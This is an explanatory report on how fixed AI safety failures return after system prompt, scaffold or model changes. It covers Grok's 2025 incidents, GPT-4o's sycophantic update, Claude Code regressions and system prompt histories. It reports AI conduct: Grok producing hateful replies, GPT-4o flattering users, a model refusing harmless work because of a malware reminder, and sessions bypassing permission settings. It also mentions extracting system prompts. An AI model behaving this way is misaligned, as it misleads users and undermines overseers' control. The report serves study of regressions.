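# How fixed safety failures return when system prompts, scaffolds or models change

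## What a safety fix is and how a later change can undo it

A safety fix is any change a company makes to an AI system to stop a known unsafe behavior, such as giving dangerous medical advice or obeying commands hidden in a web page. The change can be to any part of the system. Companies that run AI chatbots and agents also constantly rewrite their instructions, connect new tools and replace one model with the next, and most of these changes have nothing to do with safety.

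A later change can undo the fix. Silent reintroduction happens when that change had another purpose and no test or alarm detects the result, so the old failure returns without the company knowing. Documented cases in AI systems are rare, partly because nobody can report a return they have not noticed. Much of the evidence is therefore indirect. It shows that routine changes often disturb behaviour, but not that a particular fix was lost.

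### One message through a deployed system

In an invented example, an online pharmacy has a chat assistant. A parent writes that her four-year-old still has a fever two hours after a dose of paracetamol, and asks whether she can give more. It is too early for another dose, but the assistant used to say yes to some questions like this one until the pharmacy fixed the problem.

The message first reaches the scaffold, the software around the model. The scaffold may pass it to a filter, a separate classifier or model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. The scaffold then assembles the text that the model will read. This text starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the pharmacy's developers wrote and that the parent does not see. After that, it contains the earlier turns of the conversation, any notes the scaffold has kept about this customer, and descriptions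 of the tools the model may call. It may also include passages from product leaflets that a search component called a retriever has selected.

The scaffold sends all this to the model with some settings, including reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. The model's output then depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. If the model writes a request to look up the minimum interval between doses, the scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. An agent on a long task may repeat this loop many times. The finished reply passes an output filter and appears on the parent's screen.

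*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, uses a different division. It defines an agent's state at step t as A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t), where the four components are model parameters, memory and context, tools and skills, and workflow. The agents in the survey update their own memory or skills as they work, so the system can change between step t and step t+1 without a developer releasing anything.

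### Where a fix can sit

The pharmacy could have put its fix in any of these parts.

| Part | What the pharmacy's fix might be | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on conversations in which the model asks about the last dose | The company that trains the model, with every new version |
| System prompt | A line requiring the child's weight and the time of the last dose before any advice | The pharmacy's developers; in some products also the user |
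| Scaffold | A step that looks up the minimum interval and adds it to the text | The pharmacy's engineers and the suppliers of its tools |
| Filter | A classifier that blocks dosing advice for children if the reply ignores the last dose | Whoever runs the filter, which may be the model's provider |
| Settings | Higher reasoning effort for medical questions | Whoever sets the default; sometimes the user |

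How long a fix takes to ship depends heavily on which part of the system it changes. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company saw the problem clearly by Sunday and changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began rolling back to the earlier version, which took around 24 hours. New weights take longer to ship. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, each with new post-training, the stage in which developers shape the behaviour of a base model.

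Scaffold repairs can be fast or slow. When CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, reported a chain of flaws that let an attacker hijack an agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic took fifteen days to fix a bug in its coding agent, Claude Code. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the faulty change went out on 26 March 2026 and the repair on 10 April, and finding and confirming the cause took over a week of that time.

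A fix in the weights can also come too late for a model's release. OpenAI's models had picked up a harmless habit of mentioning goblins, which *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces to a reward signal in training. The company removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. So the developers added a line against mentioning goblins to the instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The post also gives users a command that starts Codex without that line.

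An urgent fix therefore tends to go into the prompt first, and the prompt is also one of the easiest parts to edit. But a fix there may not reach every product that uses the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, updates to the prompts of the Claude apps do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies build on the model. If the pharmacy uses the API, a safety line that Anthropic adds for its own app users does not protect the pharmacy's customers.

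The parts also change at different times. Besides the session bug, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March, which it reversed on 7 April, and added a prompt line against wordiness on 16 April, which it reversed on 20 April. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. All three reduced quality, but Anthropic's account mentions no lost safety fix.

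### Four conditions

In the strict sense, silent reintroduction requires four things:

- The developers knew of the failure.
- A fix stopped it.
- A change made for another purpose undid the fix.
- No test or alarm reported the return.

Each condition rules out a case that can look the same to the parent. If nobody at the pharmacy knew of the dosing problem before an update, its appearance afterwards is a new failure. It may be just as dangerous, but no one could have kept a test for it. If the fix never worked, the failure never stopped. If someone finds a wording that gets around the fix while it still holds for the original question, that is an attack on a working fix, and it needs no change to the system. If a test flags the bad answer before release, the company can still stop the regression.

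Whether a fix worked is probably the hardest of the four to establish. A team may close the case after seeing the one reported conversation come out right. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful path is enough to establish an attack, but a recovery has to cover every relevant place where the same influence could act again. They argue that scores for immediate blocking cannot show whether the cause was repaired or only the event was stopped. They found little work that tests whether a repair holds as an agent continues to change.

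ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is a useful, though harmless, test case. OpenAI knew of the habit from November 2025. In March 2026 it retired a "Nerdy" personality that produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its goblin mentions, and mentions fell. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. It is debatable whether the behaviour was ever fixed, because creature words were still in GPT-5.5's training data. Employees noticed the habit's return as soon as they began testing the model in Codex.

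### Four routes of loss

Suppose the pharmacy chose to add a line to the prompt telling the model to ask for a child's weight and the time of the last dose before giving any advice on the child's dose.

The simplest way to lose the fix is to delete it. Long prompts add expense and delay to every call, so someone eventually trims them. An engineer at the pharmacy halves the prompt to speed up replies and deletes the line because nothing in the file records why it is there.

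The line can also stay in place while other text outweighs it. After complaints about long-winded answers, the pharmacy adds an instruction to reply in two sentences and avoid follow-up questions, and the model now answers the parent directly. Anthropic's instruction against wordiness was similar. It limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and, for most tasks, final responses to 100. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic ran ablations only afterwards, removing prompt lines to measure their effects on a wider set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop in coding quality. This doesn't prove that a brevity rule can cancel a safety rule, but it shows that an instruction can harm a behaviour it never mentions and that weeks of testing can miss the harm.

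Retired instructions can come back into use, as they did in xAI's Grok chatbot in July 2025. Companies keep earlier versions to restore in an emergency, but those versions don't include any fixes made since. If the pharmacy's checkout breaks and an engineer restores last month's configuration, that also restores the prompt from before the dosing fix.

The last way to undo a fix is to replace a part it depended on. Suppose the prompt line works only because the model also sees the leaflet passage on dosing intervals. The pharmacy installs a better retriever, which no longer ranks that passage in its top ten, and the model guesses the interval. *RAGFlip* (2026) measured the effect of such swaps on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. An older keyword method had found a relevant passage for 6,484 of the questions, and three newer retrievers each lost it for between 125 and 156 of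 them. Most of these losses did no further harm because the model was already answering those questions wrongly, but between 15% and 21% turned a right answer into a wrong one. The most visible change is to the model itself, and a prompt line that developers tuned on one model may not work on the next.

Someone who compares the old and new prompt files will see if a line was deleted or an old one restored. But if another instruction outweighs the fix, or a new model responds to it differently, the text is still there, and only running the system can show that the fix no longer works.

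### Regressions and negative flips

A regression is a behaviour that was acceptable before a change and is not acceptable after it. Silent reintroduction is one kind. Researchers count regressions by looking at individual test cases. A case that the old version passed and the new version fails is called a negative flip. Suppose a new version fails 30 of 1,000 cases that the old one passed, and passes 30 that the old one failed. The average score is unchanged, but there are 30 new failures, and the parent's question may be among them.

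The term comes from work on image classifiers. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as the share of all N test cases that go from right to wrong:

NFR = (1/N) × (number of cases where the old answer is right and the new answer is wrong)

Two copies of the same network, which differed only in the random values from which training began, both scored 78.3% but differed on 10.4% of the images. If each copy was right on half of those images, swapping one for the other breaks 5.2% of all cases without changing the score. Even an update from a much weaker network to a much stronger one had a negative flip rate of 3%.

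Language models behave similarly. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates within families of openly downloadable models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, yet every update broke at least 8% of the problems that the old model had solved in HumanEval, a programming test. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old model got right, which gives somewhat higher figures than the method used above (the 5.2% would become 6.6%). In one example, the answer to a question about the loudest animal on Earth changed from the blue whale to the howler monkey when Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5.

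Developers could try to predict which cases will break by checking where the old model was unsure. The flips did cluster there on multiple-choice questions, but the link was weaker on mathematics and weaker still on code. Small updates are no safer, since *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024) found more negative flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one.

These studies counted errors in image labels, sums, programs and summaries, but none followed a behaviour that a developer had deliberately fixed. Such a behaviour might be more robust than average because someone trained for it, or more fragile because it goes against what the model would otherwise do. Sheng and Lu also leave changes to system prompts and scaffolds to future work.

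### A precedent from ordinary software

A case with all four conditions on record has to come from ordinary software. Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to remote computers over an encrypted connection. In 2006 its developers fixed a flaw in the server, listed publicly as CVE-2006-5051. The flaw was a race condition, in which an interruption at the wrong moment could crash the server or possibly let an attacker run code on it. According to Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024), the fix held from version 4.4p1 until version 8.5p1 reintroduced the flaw.

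A change to logging reopened it. In October 2020, according to the OpenBSD commit log, the developers revised the log functions so that each would receive the file name and line number of its caller. The team first writes OpenSSH for the OpenBSD operating system, then merges each change into a "portable" edition for Linux and other systems. Damien Miller, the developer responsible, writes in *Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem* (Miller, 2025) that two lines specific to the portable edition got lost in a merge of about 500 lines. Reviewers check essentially every non-trivial change to OpenSSH before it goes in, but nobody reviews it again when it is merged into the portable edition.

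The loss went unreported for more than three and a half years, until Qualys, a security company, found the flaw in 2024. It received a new number, CVE-2024-6387. By then, internet searches showed over 14 million potentially vulnerable servers. OpenSSH 9.8 fixed the flaw on 1 July. According to its release notes (OpenSSH, 2024), the flaw affected versions 8.5p1 to 9.7p1, but OpenBSD was not vulnerable.

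In laboratory conditions the attack needed six to eight hours of continuous connections on average, so a vulnerable server could easily have passed a quick test. A quick test could also miss a chatbot's dangerous answer if it appears only once in several hundred conversations. The OpenSSH mistake was easier to examine because it consisted of two missing lines in a public record, and Miller could invite his critics to search that record for similar mistakes. A company that replaces a model's weights has no such lines to compare.

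## Company reports of production incidents

When a live AI system starts misbehaving, outsiders seldom learn why unless the company publishes an explanation. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one since the start of 2025. Their reports contain details that no outside researcher could measure, such as the hour a change went live, the reason for it and sometimes the exact prompt line that caused the problem. They show that changes made for ordinary reasons have harmed the behaviour of widely used products. But none of them documents all four conditions of silent reintroduction, and they mostly lack evidence of an earlier fix that had worked.

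### Grok, February to July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In February 2025 an xAI engineer instructed it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that X users spotted the problem first and that Grok's replies revealed the instruction to them. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee and removed the instruction.

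Removing it did not restore Grok's old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer than before. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or output adjustments. Different search results could also have caused the shift, which xAI did not explain. An unchanged prompt file is therefore weak evidence that a model still behaves the same way.

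IT-Online reported that early on 14 May, somebody at xAI changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give what the company called "a specific response on a political topic". Grok began telling users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about unrelated things, such as a photo of a dog or a baseball player's performance. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the behaviour that day, and by the next day Grok seemed normal again. xAI restored the earlier prompt and said that the change had circumvented its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

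The edit may also have affected Grok's answers on a subject it was not aimed at. On 15 May Grok questioned the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust and suggested that someone might have manipulated it for political reasons. xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change. The Decoder suggested that Grok had reportedly received instructions to be broadly sceptical of "mainstream narratives" and may have applied them to the Holocaust as well. The only evidence for that wording is Grok's replies to users about its own prompt, and Grok may have invented the wording.

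Neither edit counts as silent reintroduction, because whoever made them wanted only to change Grok's political answers, and xAI has described no earlier fix that either edit undid. The lapse in control did recur, since xAI blamed an unauthorised edit in February and another three months later.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that feeds into the Grok bot and unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions on how to interpret users' posts. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without provocation. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI saw the replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. The bot stayed online until mid-afternoon, 16 hours after the update, although xAI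 had promised a round-the-clock monitoring team in May.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations on the instructions and blamed three lines, which the software developer Simon Willison reprinted in full (Willison (2025)):

- One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and to reflect that in its response.
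- The last told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat information from the original post.

xAI's explanation is that, to be engaging, Grok sometimes ignored its core values and voiced unethical or controversial opinions. The instruction to match a post's tone made it put agreement with earlier posts in the thread ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. If users had already posted hate speech there, Grok reinforced it. xAI did not attribute a separate effect to the line about political correctness. It also published no counts, so outsiders cannot tell how much each line contributed or whether any of them would have done harm alone. Two of the three look like ordinary style guidance, and a reviewer searching the prompt for dangerous content could easily have approved them.

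The July update meets two of the four conditions fairly well. xAI has not said what the update was for, but it did not intend to bring the instructions back, and no test stopped them from going live. It is unclear whether the update undid a safety fix, because xAI called the instructions deprecated without explaining why it had retired them. The update is a clear case of silent reintroduction if xAI had withdrawn them because they produced hateful replies, but not if it had only wanted a different style.

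After the antisemitic posts, xAI removed permission to be politically incorrect from the prompt of Grok 3, the model then in use. On 11 July, its successor, Grok 4, still had permission to make "politically incorrect statements" if it could support them well, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). xAI either failed to carry the repair over to the new model's prompt or decided that Grok 4 did not need it.

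The name "MechaHitler" also came back. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme that called it MechaHitler. On 15 July, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of "past Grok", Musk or xAI. The known failure had returned even though its fix was still in place, because the deprecated instructions had stayed out of the prompt and the new answer had a different cause. A check that the old lines were still absent would have passed, but asking Grok for its name might have found the problem.

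### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI traced the flattering version of GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, not to an edited instruction. In this kind of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

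Invented numbers show how this can happen without anyone touching the primary signal. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

When the weight on user feedback, w, is zero, the candid answer scores 0.2 higher than the flattering one. The two score equally at w = 1/3, and above that training rewards flattery. The primary signal still scores the candid answer higher by the same margin, but user feedback now outweighs it.

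OpenAI's tests missed the effect partly because none of the evaluations before deployment tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harms by malicious users, and research on related problems such as emotional reliance had not yet become part of the process. The more general offline tests looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data as the new reward signal, so the agreeable answers that training had encouraged were likely to score well.

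Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, which the metrics had not shown, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable metrics. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. OpenAI edited the system prompt that Sunday night as a stopgap until the rollback, which was slower partly because the company wanted to avoid introducing new problems. The prompt edit was the main remedy for less than a day, and OpenAI published no measurement of how much it helped.

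It is also unclear from OpenAI's account whether the new lines stayed in the prompt once the older model was back. If they did, that model was running with instructions nobody had written for it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also listed changes to training and system prompts among its longer-term remedies. An emergency line and a permanent one can look identical in a prompt file, which makes it harder for a later editor to know which is safe to delete.

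Judged by the four conditions, this case offers strong evidence of the change but weak evidence of an earlier fix. The update was made for another purpose, and the result did not come from a formal test. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, discourages it. But the company did not describe an earlier version that was badly sycophantic and then repaired. The primary reward signal had been restraining the behaviour all along. The incident is still good evidence that training for one purpose can weaken a restraint in the weights, where comparing text files would not reveal the loss.

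### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The three changes to Claude Code were a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and a limit on the length of its replies. Testing missed each one for a different reason.

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in the product, but users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. It then added a notice at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most people stayed on the default. Letting users change a setting therefore does little to protect them if the default is wrong.

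The reasoning bug came from an attempt to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model can see why it made an edit or called a tool. The service also caches the conversation to avoid processing it from scratch each time. The cache expires after an hour without activity, which makes resuming the session expensive. Engineers meant to drop the old reasoning once, when a user resumed such a session. Instead, the service dropped all but the latest block of reasoning on every later request in the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost.

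The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff used it without catching the bug. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, which tests rarely include. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

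The symptoms were forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool, and Anthropic reported no unsafe action. Losing earlier reasoning could plausibly remove a safety precaution, though, because an agent's reasons for not doing something may exist only there. For example, an agent may have decided to leave a customer database alone because the backup is incomplete. If it loses that reasoning, no prompt or filter would replace the precaution. Nothing in the incident shows that this happened.

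Anthropic added the length limit because Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor. It also used training and interface changes to reduce wordiness, but the prompt line had an outsized effect. The 3% drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on one evaluation, from a broader set than Anthropic had used before release. Anthropic blamed the line in combination with other prompt changes, so the line might have done less harm alone.

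A drop of three percentage points is easy to miss. If the old prompt passes 80% of cases and the new one 77%, a team testing each prompt on a separate random sample would need about 2,900 cases per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running both prompts on the same cases can reduce that number, but a few dozen cases would often be too few to reveal the drop.

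Anthropic published no safety measurement alongside the 3% figure, so the limit's effect on safety is unknown. Replies limited to 100 words could contain less harmful detail, but they could also leave out warnings or questions.

Users noticed the decline long before Anthropic could explain it. The company began investigating complaints in early March, but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither staff use nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but it describes similar symptoms.

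The lower effort default may have lasted longer for some subscribers than Anthropic's account suggests. Anthropic dated the return to higher effort to 7 April and considered all three problems resolved by 20 April. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the 7 April version raised the default for business customers and API users. Pro and Max subscribers appear only in the 22 April entry, in the later notes from Anthropic (2026). Unless Anthropic had already changed their setting another way, they had the lower default for 49 days instead of 34.

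There is weaker evidence that the length limit stayed in the prompt after Anthropic announced its removal. InfoQ reported that a Reddit user had confirmed the "verbosity instructions" were still there. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the ones Anthropic said it had removed, and may have belonged to other instructions about brevity.

All three changes were made for ordinary reasons and passed the tests, but as far as Anthropic has said, none of them undid a safety fix.

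### The malware reminder

A Claude Code complaint from the same period involves an actual safety measure. Whenever the model read a file, the scaffold added a reminder to consider whether the file was malware. Users reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code and tracking bugs, that this made the model refuse harmless work. The title of their report begins with "Regression" and includes the phrase "still causes subagent refusals", where a subagent is an extra instance of the model that handles part of a task.

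In *Regression*, the Hacker News discussion of that report, a developer described the same problem in Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic supplies the scaffold. The model would check a file, conclude that it was not malware, then take the reminder to mean that it must not write any code, and quit. The checks took time, and the developer's company paid for each session. The developer understood that Anthropic had dealt with the issue once before, and hoped it would do so again.

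Anthropic's release notes support part of this account. On 1 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had removed the reminder because it could cause "spurious refusals" on older models, which confirms that the reminder existed and had the side effect users described. The earlier fix is harder to confirm, because none of the hundreds of changes listed in the notes for 2 to 18 April is a repair to this reminder. The users may have seen a fix stop working, or one that had never applied to subagents. In either case, the failure was false refusals, which are inconvenient and cost money but are not unsafe behaviour.

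Removing the protective instruction may matter more for safety than the complaint does. Anthropic deleted it so that the model would stop refusing harmless requests, and announced the change in one line among many unrelated ones. Anthropic may have had good reasons, and the instruction was probably a weak defence, since Claude stopped scanning one set of files after a participant in the discussion told it that the code was not malware. But Anthropic published no test of whether the affected models still refuse to improve real malware without the instruction. If they do not, the fix for needless refusals has brought back the failure that the instruction was meant to prevent.

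As a workaround, one user suggested altering the Claude Code program to blank out the reminder, or filtering the reminder out before it reached the model. Another was staying on Opus 4.6 and the last version of Claude Code built around it. People who freeze a version like this avoid new regressions but also miss later safety fixes.

### Smaller cases in release notes

Most product changes never get their own incident report. Claude Code's 2026 release notes list several changes that resemble the loss of a fix, though each entry is only a line or two long.

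The entry for 4 April is the most relevant to safety. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach. On Linux, one of its restrictions blocks a type of connection between programs on the same computer. That day Anthropic added a missing helper program to its installation packages, "restoring" the block for sandboxed commands. The word implies that the protection had existed and then stopped working for at least some users. Anthropic did not say when or why it stopped, or who discovered the problem, so the entry is consistent with silent reintroduction but does not establish it.

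When a company's administrator withdrew permission for a command, Claude Code sessions already running kept allowing it until they restarted. Anthropic listed a fix on 8 April and again, in nearly the same words, on 9 April. An outsider cannot tell whether the first fix failed or somebody copied the line into both lists.

New features can also bypass an existing safeguard. On 11 May Anthropic introduced a screen for managing many Claude Code sessions at once. Until a correction on 15 May, background sessions that users started from this screen ignored the permission mode in their settings file and used "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. Users who had chosen to approve each action themselves did not get that protection in these sessions, though it still worked in sessions started the existing ways.

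In two further cases Anthropic openly reversed a fix. Claude Code can give an agent a separate working copy of a project. On 4 May Anthropic changed how it made these copies so that they would include work the user had not yet uploaded. On 7 May it added a setting that restored the old behaviour by default, and told users how to keep the new one. On 4 November it removed a fix that had preserved the model's earlier thinking when users resumed certain old conversations, and warned that this thinking "can now be dropped". Neither was a safety fix, but the first case shows that a fix can stop being the default after just three days, and users who skipped the release notes would have had no warning.

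### Which failures lead to a report

The larger incidents lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Incident | Time live | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Not published | X users |
| Grok, May 2025 | About a day | X users and a reporter |
| Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | xAI, by its own account |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About five days | Some testers before launch, then OpenAI and users |
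| Claude Code, lower effort | 34 days, perhaps 49 for some subscribers | Users |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 15 days | Users |
| Claude Code, length limit | 4 days | Anthropic, while investigating complaints |

The shortest incidents were mostly the most conspicuous. People notice within hours when a public bot praises Hitler, but they can argue for weeks about whether a coding assistant has become slightly worse. The Claude Code users were at least experienced developers who could judge the work. The parent in the pharmacy example asks about the next dose because she does not know the answer, so she has no reason to complain about a confident wrong reply. Errors in automated systems are also easy to miss because nobody reads each answer. InfoQ quoted one commenter who said that quality drops there go unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream".

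Companies also choose what to disclose. All the longer explanations followed public complaints. xAI did not reveal exactly how it had changed Grok in May or who had made the change. Anthropic described its three changes in detail, but when it made a "lean system prompt" the default for newer models on 28 May, it announced this in one line and did not list what it had removed. The recurring failure that OpenAI has described most fully, ChatGPT's goblin habit, was harmless. A company that found that a dangerous failure had returned in its product would have legal and commercial reasons to say less.

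For the same reason, nobody can calculate from these reports how often fixes fail. Anthropic published 16 versions of Claude Code between 2 and 18 April 2026. Its release notes labelled four bugs as regressions from a particular earlier version, and all four were easy to notice, such as a keyboard shortcut that stopped working or a login that failed. Outsiders do not know how many of the 16 versions weakened a safety behaviour, how many safety tests Anthropic ran on them, or how many problems it caught before release. Companies usually don't publish the returning failures they catch in testing, and they can't report the ones nobody notices. No published case meets all four conditions, but this could be because fixed failures rarely return or because they often return without the public learning of it.

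## What published and leaked system prompts show about fixes

Companies rarely publish incident reports, but they often revise their system prompts, and outsiders can read many of the versions. Comparing them shows when a company added, reworded or removed a corrective line, but not how the model behaved. When a line disappears, the company has moved or dropped the fix, but the failure may not have come back.

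### Where the texts come from

Anthropic keeps a dated archive of the system prompts for Claude.ai and the Claude mobile apps, going back to July 2024. The text and dates come from the company, so they are reliable for the prompts the archive covers. But the archive excludes Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. It also omits the tool descriptions that the model reads, according to Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026).

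Deletions are hard to spot in the archive. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5*, a page from the Spanish edition with the prompts in English, puts asterisks around text that changed between versions, but deleted text leaves nothing to mark. A paragraph on list formatting was in the November 2025 prompt and is missing from the January 2026 one, which a reader can find only by comparing the complete versions. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes a script that makes this comparison every day and asks a language model to list any rules that Anthropic dropped or loosened.

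xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub in May 2025, after the "white genocide" replies. These files are official too, but they need not contain everything the model reads. The deprecated instructions that made Grok praise Hitler that July came back through an update to other code.

For most other products, the only copies of the system prompt are those users extracted, usually by getting the chatbot to repeat its instructions. Collectors try this in several chats to check that the text isn't made up. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for second copies of 88 such prompts from six collections. They found one for 50 of the products, but only 22 of those pairs overlapped by more than 70%. A poor match doesn't mean that a copy is fake, because some copies include tool definitions and others don't, and many date from different days. But these differences make leaked copies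 weak evidence of when a line disappeared.

Claude Code's prompts are easier to recover because they are part of the program that users install. For *cchistory*, Zechner (2025) downloaded old versions, sent each one the word "hello" and recorded what it transmitted to Anthropic. This method gives the exact text for a known version without relying on the model to recite it, but it can't capture anything Anthropic adds on its own servers.

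### How corrective lines come and go

Claude 3.7's prompt told the model to count letters step by step, since chatbots were known for miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". When Claude 4 came out in May 2025, its prompt no longer had that line or several similar ones, but the model still got the strawberry question right, probably because Anthropic had trained the behaviour into the weights. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls such a line a "hot fix" and suggests that companies use one when a flaw is hard to train out or is reported too late. OpenAI added its line about goblins to Codex's prompt because that flaw was reported too late.

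Other lines of Claude models have had less orderly histories. The table includes models from the Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable lines, each of which has its own prompt.

| Instruction | Prompts that include it | Later or neighbouring prompts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not open a reply by praising the question | Claude 4 (May 2025) | Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 (autumn 2025) |
| Donald Trump is the current president | Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Opus 4.5 (January 2026); Opus 4.7 (April 2026) |
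| Avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" | Opus 4.6; Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Opus 4.7; Fable 5 |
| Do not encourage the user to keep talking | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic added the line against praise about a month after OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, probably in response. It had removed the line by the time it released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and didn't publish a reason.

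The note about the president corrected a factual error. Earlier models were trained on data about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, so they would deny that he was president. Willison attributes the note's removal to Opus 4.7's more recent training data. That makes the removal reasonable for Opus 4.7, but a company that rolled back to an older model and kept the new prompt could see the error return.

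The line about "genuinely" is the archive's closest match to a fixed failure returning. Willison assumed that Anthropic had removed the line because Opus 4.7 no longer overused such words. Less than five months later, it was in the prompt for Fable 5.1, with an added explanation that these words sound disingenuous. But the Fable models may never have lost the habit, and Anthropic clearly knew about it when it wrote the new line. The case shows only that a company can need the same correction for one model after dropping it for another.

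The last row concerns a passage on users' wellbeing in Fable 5's prompt, which told the model not to foster over-reliance, thank people merely for reaching out or ask them to keep talking. Willison, using the official text, and Breunig, using a leaked copy, both found that Fable 5.1's prompt no longer had this passage. Breunig guesses that the rules made conversations end too abruptly or, less charitably, that they reduced use of the product. The same section gained a line telling the model not to say that self-harm works or helps, even if the user says so first.

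The over-reliance rules may still exist somewhere else. Fable 5's prompt also told the model to warn an abusive user once before ending the conversation with a special tool. Fable 5.1's published prompt doesn't mention the tool, but when Willison asked about it, the model described a detailed procedure for using it. The model attributed the procedure to a block of text that comes after the core prompt. Anthropic does not publish that block. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but if this answer was right, Anthropic had moved the rules for the tool there.

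### Safety rules that change without disappearing

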